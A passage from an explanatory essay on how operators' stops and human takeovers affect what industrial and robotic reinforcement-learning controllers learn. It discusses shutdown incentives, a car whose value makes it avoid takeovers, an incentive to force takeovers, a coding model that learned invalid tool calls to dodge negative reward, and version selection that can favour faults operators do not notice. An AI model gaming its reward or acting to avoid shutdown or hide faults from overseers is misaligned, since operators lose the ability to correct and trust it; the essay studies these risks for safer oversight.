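If engineers had retrained the policy directly on plant records, the effect of a stop would have depended on how they recorded it. Standard dynamic policy programming estimates future value from the policy's own preferences for the next state, regardless of what anyone actually did there. In this respect it resembles Q-learning and the modified version of Sarsa. An operator's override would therefore not by itself lower the value of the actions before it, as long as the records included the operator's valve settings and did not mark the handback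 as a termination.

Yokogawa's current workflow could also teach a controller to rely on human intervention in a less obvious way. Donepudi and colleagues describe a simulator that a deep-learning program builds from two years of a plant's operating history. Suppose that whenever a column's level rose 8% above target, an operator opened a third valve that the simulator does not track. The records would show the level rising to 8% above target and then falling, apparently by itself. A controller trained in this simulator could learn to let the level climb, because the level would fall again without any action from the controller. At the real plant, the level would fall only if an operator opened the valve.

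Past interventions would then have influenced the policy in a way that made further interventions more likely. Engineers can prevent this by including every valve that operators adjust, or by checking the simulator against periods when nobody intervened.

### Formal adoption and the ENEOS account of 2026

A month before ENEOS Materials officially adopted the controller in March 2023, Yokogawa began selling the algorithm as a service for edge controllers, small industrial computers installed near the equipment they run.

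The most recent detailed account of the column is Sakura's talk at YNOW2026, Yokogawa's customer conference. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage of it. Sakura said the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems, and had handled daily changes in the composition of the material entering the column.

Sakura works for the company that runs the column and is in a good position to know. But a speaker in that setting had little reason to dwell on failures, and "model-related" could exclude a faulty sensor or a lost connection. The account omits how many hours the controller has been off in those four years and how often operators stopped it. A log of handbacks, with the reason for each, would be better evidence of its reliability and of the operators' confidence than its length of service.

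### Aramco and a standard product

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Several FKDPP agents jointly control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the solution to drive the gases out so that the plant can reuse it. As at JSR, Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator before connecting them to the plant's control system and existing safety functions. It introduced the agents in three phases.

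The first results showed 10% to 15% less use of amine and steam and around 5% less electricity, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa also reported a significant decrease in manual intervention by operators, without giving a number. Operators may have intervened less because the process was steadier, as the company also reported, or because they had grown more willing to leave the agents alone, as the staff at Yokkaichi did, or both. Counting interventions is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

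Handing control back to operators is more complicated with several agents. If operators stop one agent, the others have to work with a person or a conventional controller in its place, and their simulator training may not have included that combination. Stopping all the agents together might then be safest. Yokogawa did not say in its announcement whether operators at Fadhili can stop the agents individually or whether training covered such partial stops.

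Gopalakrishnan mentions a smaller trial at a Japanese brewery, where the algorithm cut fermentation time from 336 hours to 240. He estimates that a typical project takes one to two years, though this may fall as the technology becomes a standard product. Yokogawa (2026) announced in a Japanese-language press release that a new version of its control system, CENTUM R7.02, would support AI control and go on sale on 19 November 2026.

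## How switching a controller off can change what is learned later

Yokogawa reported, among other results, that manual intervention fell at Fadhili. Some robotics researchers train directly for fewer interventions by giving a car or robot a lower return whenever a person takes over. Human stops can also shape a controller whose return doesn't include them, if engineers keep the versions that operators leave running and discard the ones operators switch off.

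### A car that learned from its safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a two-seat electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. A neural network received the image from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. If the car left its lane and could not recover, a safety driver took the controls, which ended the episode.

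The takeover carried no penalty of its own, but no reward counted after it, which limited the return. With a discount factor of 0.9, a car that held 10 km/h indefinitely would have a value of 100, and an immediate takeover would reduce that to 0. A takeover ten steps ahead would reduce the value by 35. Slowing to 9 km/h for those ten steps would reduce it by about 6.5, so slowing would raise the expected return if it made the takeover at least 19 percentage points less likely. If the car made ten decisions a second, a takeover more than about four and a half seconds ahead would reduce the value by less than 1.

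The answer to all four earlier questions is therefore yes. Takeovers happened in training, the car could prevent them by steering, they lowered the return, and they fell within the horizon. The car had a shutdown incentive, and without it the reward would have given the car little reason to steer.

The best version trained for 11 episodes, covering 195.5 metres in 15 minutes, and then drove the whole road without a takeover. A car that drove straight at a constant speed needed 11 takeovers over the same distance.

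Some takeovers had nothing to do with bad driving, such as those made to let other drivers use the road. For these, Kendall and colleagues added an "undo" command that deleted the episode and restored the model to its earlier state. The people running the experiment therefore decided whether each stop affected training. An operator who took back control of a plant for planned maintenance would need a similar command if stops affected the controller's training.

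Kendall and colleagues warn that a car trained this way might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain. On a single lane, the car had no such manoeuvres to avoid. It could only steer and change speed, and the driver could see the road, so the easiest way to prevent a takeover was to drive well. Kendall and colleagues also expect the training signal to weaken as the car improves and takeovers become rare.

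*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) describes a pavement robot whose neural network predicted, while the robot ran, which actions would lead a person to disengage it. The robot planned its movements to avoid those actions, and could lower the chance of being disengaged only by choosing where to go. Nothing in the published descriptions of the industrial controllers comes as close to evaluating the chance of switch-off at every step.

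### When takeovers are the only reward

In *RLIF*, Jianlan Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced the task reward with one that gave a step −1 if a person took over immediately afterwards and 0 otherwise. (Jerry Luo, who worked on BCOOLER, is a different person.) They reasoned that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision gives a poor example to imitate, but the decision to brake is evidence that the car should not have got into that position.

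With this reward, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It reached a 100% success rate after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

A robot arm that never moved would get a perfect score of 0 if its supervisor left it alone, but supervisors tend to take over. *Q-OIL* (2026) logged eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that they usually took over when it stopped making progress, so their impatience helped define the task. Plant operators may have the opposite habit, since an unfamiliar valve movement is more likely to worry them than a still valve.

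Luo, Dong and colleagues also simulated supervisors of varying quality. One kind usually took over when its own action would have been better than the robot's by a set margin, and rarely otherwise. Another took over at random. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, policies trained with the first kind scored 78 on average, where 100 is expert performance, while those trained with the second scored 35. The difference was smaller for the one-legged robot Hopper, where the scores were 109 and 91. When the researchers made the first kind of supervisor worse at judging actions, the policies trained with it got worse too.

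They proved a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(J, S) + δε / (1 − γ)

J is the shortfall of a policy that follows the supervisor's judgement of which actions are good, and S is the shortfall of the supervisor's own actions. The margin δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the supervisor steps in, and ε measures how often the learned policy differs from the supervisor's. Because the formula uses the smaller of J and S, a supervisor who judges actions well but performs them badly can still train a good policy. If the supervisor's judgement and actions are both poor, the guarantee is weak no matter how long training lasts.

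Real supervisors' corrections are not always improvements. In *Q-OIL*, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) found that noisy intervention labels made learned policies worse in simulated driving.

This kind of training therefore favours anything that makes a takeover less likely. It produces better driving if the driver notices bad driving and the car has no easier way to avoid a takeover.

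### Small penalties and separate predictions

Newer systems often limit the penalty for a takeover. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich to insert parts and route cables. The arm received a reward of 10 for completing a task and −2 for failing. A takeover subtracted 0.05 from the reward for the step before it, 0.03 from the step before that and 0.018 from the one before that. Only the first two takeovers in an episode were penalized, so the penalties could total at most about 0.2.

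Even these small penalties sped up learning. On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, it reached only 92% after 30 minutes, and people had to intervene throughout. The task reward came only at the end of an episode, so the penalties gave the arm earlier information about what was going wrong.

Larger penalties can make a system too cautious. In simulations of a running robot, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that raising the penalty made the robot safer but lowered its return. A program decided when to intervene, so the tests do not show how human supervisors would have affected the result.

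Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand without including takeovers in the return. A network predicted whether the operator would press a takeover pedal at the next step, and this prediction adjusted the policy directly without entering the value estimate. They argue that takeovers reflect an operator's habits and attention as well as real risk, and that a penalty in the return would carry those habits into the value of earlier steps. Because the prediction covered only the next step, it created no incentive for the hand to act now to prevent a takeover several minutes later.

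Yin and colleagues then switched off the pedal and measured how often the hand completed its tasks, counting drops and timeouts as failures. It succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts across five tasks, 17 to 30 percentage points better than a version without the predictive model. Testing with the pedal off let them check that the hand had become better at the work and had not merely learned to satisfy the operator, whereas Kendall and colleagues had measured takeovers in their test as well as in training. However, a single operator supervised all the training and knew which method was running.

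A robot that does better work does not always need fewer human takeovers. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a robot's policy can depart from people's corrections, with tighter limits where the corrections are consistent. On three real tasks, the robot succeeded more often and needed less help than one trained with a rival method. On a simulated bowl-placing task, it also succeeded more often (90% against 77%), but its intervention rate was slightly higher (27.4% against 26.2%).

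### When a takeover improves the score

A human takeover can also raise the controller's return. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) warns that a car near the edge of the road might learn to drive off it to force a human to take over. The car's value estimate covered the combined driving of the car and the human, so it included the benefit of the takeover. To discourage this, the method applied a mild penalty at the first step of each takeover, based on how much the car's action differed from the human's.

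In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They did not penalise the robots when a human took over. Each step gave a reward of −1 until the robot finished the task, and failure gave a large negative reward. They labelled every human correction as a good action, and the return could include the steps after it.

This is like counting the fallback's energy in the earlier cooling example, except that here the fallback may be better than the learned policy. Suppose the robot would need 300 more steps to finish alone, but a person can step in and finish in 200. An action that prompts the person to step in then looks 100 steps better than one that leaves the robot to finish alone. People supervised only some of the episodes, which would weaken this effect. One trained robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, so it evidently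 did not depend on people stepping in.

Other projects use takeovers mainly as examples to imitate. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same method for a humanoid robot in shops and also treats every correction as good. *TakeAD* (2025) trains a driving policy to imitate experts' takeovers and then adjusts it towards the experts' preferences.

Discarding bad records can also create an incentive to produce them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 2026) describes an example involving Composer, a coding model that learns from its users' responses. The engineers discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

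In the earlier cooling example, dropping interrupted runs gave the controller no reason to seek or avoid a handback. That holds only if the controller cannot tell when a run is going badly. If it can, and its actions can get the run dropped, it has a reason to cause a handback so that the bad score is not counted. The "undo" command would have had the same weakness if the car could have caused the situations in which people used it.

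### Selection among versions

Human reactions can affect which versions of a controller stay in use, even if no version's return includes those reactions. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, and it compares versions on live users. In one comparison, the newer version drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. If engineers decide which versions to keep partly from such results, they will tend to drop the ones that annoy people, whatever reward those versions were trained on.

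Plant engineers can do the same thing more slowly, by revising a controller or restoring an older one because operators kept switching it off. BCOOLER's networks were retrained every day, but human stops would have selected among the versions only if someone had compared them and rejected those that people stopped more often. The revised model of the JSR column is a more plausible case, because the engineers who revised it considered the old model's record at the plant.

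Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selection can lead a learner to act on an incentive that training was supposed to hide. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. They were concerned with systems that raise their scores by changing their own future inputs. For instance, a news recommender could improve its predictions by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

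In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets an average reward of 0, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should have ignored the next reward and defected.

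With ordinary training, the learner almost always chose not to cooperate. Adding population-based training led many learners to cooperate. This method runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies from the highest-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and so were copied more often. Larger populations and more frequent copying made the effect stronger.

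Cooperation appeared even when copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current score already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. The same correlation can mislead a learner even without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time.

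A short training horizon, such as BCOOLER's 15 minutes, therefore does not protect against selection. Engineers who compare versions over a three-month trial in effect apply a second objective with a three-month horizon.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the small tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly its ordinary level, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and copying after every step. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where selection had improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests more.

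A company could imitate context swapping by rotating versions of a controller between shifts or similar plants. If one version made operators less watchful, much of the benefit would then go to its successor. But a stop during a version's own shift would still count against it, so rotation would not remove the pressure to avoid alarming people in the short term.

### Two versions with the same energy use

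Suppose engineers train two versions of a cooling controller on energy use alone, and both draw 900 kW. Operators stop version A on 10% of days and version B on 2%, so the engineers keep B. If each version runs for 50 days, A will have more stops than B in about 94% of trials, so chance will seldom reverse the choice.

Whether B is the better controller depends on why operators stop it less often. The stop rate is roughly:

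stop rate = f × d + (1 − f) × a

Here f is the share of days on which the controller causes a real fault, d is the chance that operators notice the fault and stop the controller, and a is the chance that they stop it on a day without a fault. Choosing the version with the lower stop rate favours fewer faults, but it equally favours faults that operators do not notice. Three different explanations produce the same stop rates:

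| Explanation | Version A | Version B | Result of keeping B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators notice every fault, and B causes fewer | Faults on 10% of days, all noticed | Faults on 2% of days, all noticed | Fewer faults |
| B causes as many faults, but most do not show on the operators' screens | Faults on 10% of days, all noticed | Faults on 10% of days, a fifth of them noticed | As many faults, with unnoticed ones on 8% of days |
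| Neither causes faults, but A behaves less familiarly | False alarms on 10% of days | False alarms on 2% of days | Fewer false alarms |

Operators' stops select for acceptable behaviour when operators see the relevant facts, but otherwise may select for behaviour that merely does not alarm them. For example, version A might make large pump adjustments that operators notice, while version B makes constant small ones that wear out the bearings without triggering an alarm. Keeping B would leave the plant worse off, because operators would no longer catch most of the faults.

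If the versions differ only in false alarms, they draw the same power, so the plant loses no energy savings by keeping B. If A had been more efficient, the plant could have lost energy savings because A's behaviour was unfamiliar.

Training happened to produce two different policies, and the engineers kept one. B never learned to hide faults from operators. Neither version has a shutdown incentive of the kind the earlier inequality measures, because stopping the controller does not change the return in training.

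This selection is stronger when engineers have more versions to choose from. If stop rates follow a normal distribution and engineers can measure them accurately, keeping the version with the lowest rate reduces the expected stop rate by about 0.6 standard deviations when there are two versions and about 1.5 when there are ten. A plant that revises its model every few years will exert much less selection pressure than a software company that can release several versions a day.

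### Evidence that would reveal selection in a plant

Engineers cannot tell from stop rates alone which of the three explanations is right, so they would need a separate measure of faults, such as maintenance inspections, product tests or sensor readings that the operators did not see at the time. If newer versions are stopped less often but inspectors find just as many faults, the engineers have probably been selecting for behaviour that does not alarm operators.

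To show that stops had any influence on which version the engineers chose, outsiders would need a log of every stop that recorded the version in use, the operator's reason and what the screens displayed. They would also need to know why the engineers retired each version.

Operators' habits change too, as they did at the JSR plant, so a falling stop rate does not prove that newer versions behave differently. Engineers could check by restoring an old version for a few shifts. If operators now stop it less often than they used to, at least some of the fall comes from the operators. Disabling the operators' switch at a real plant would be too dangerous, but engineers could run every version in a simulator without human stops and compare the faults, much as Yin and colleagues tested their robot hand with the pedal off.

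The main published accounts of the three deployments contain no log of stops and no comparison of this kind between versions.
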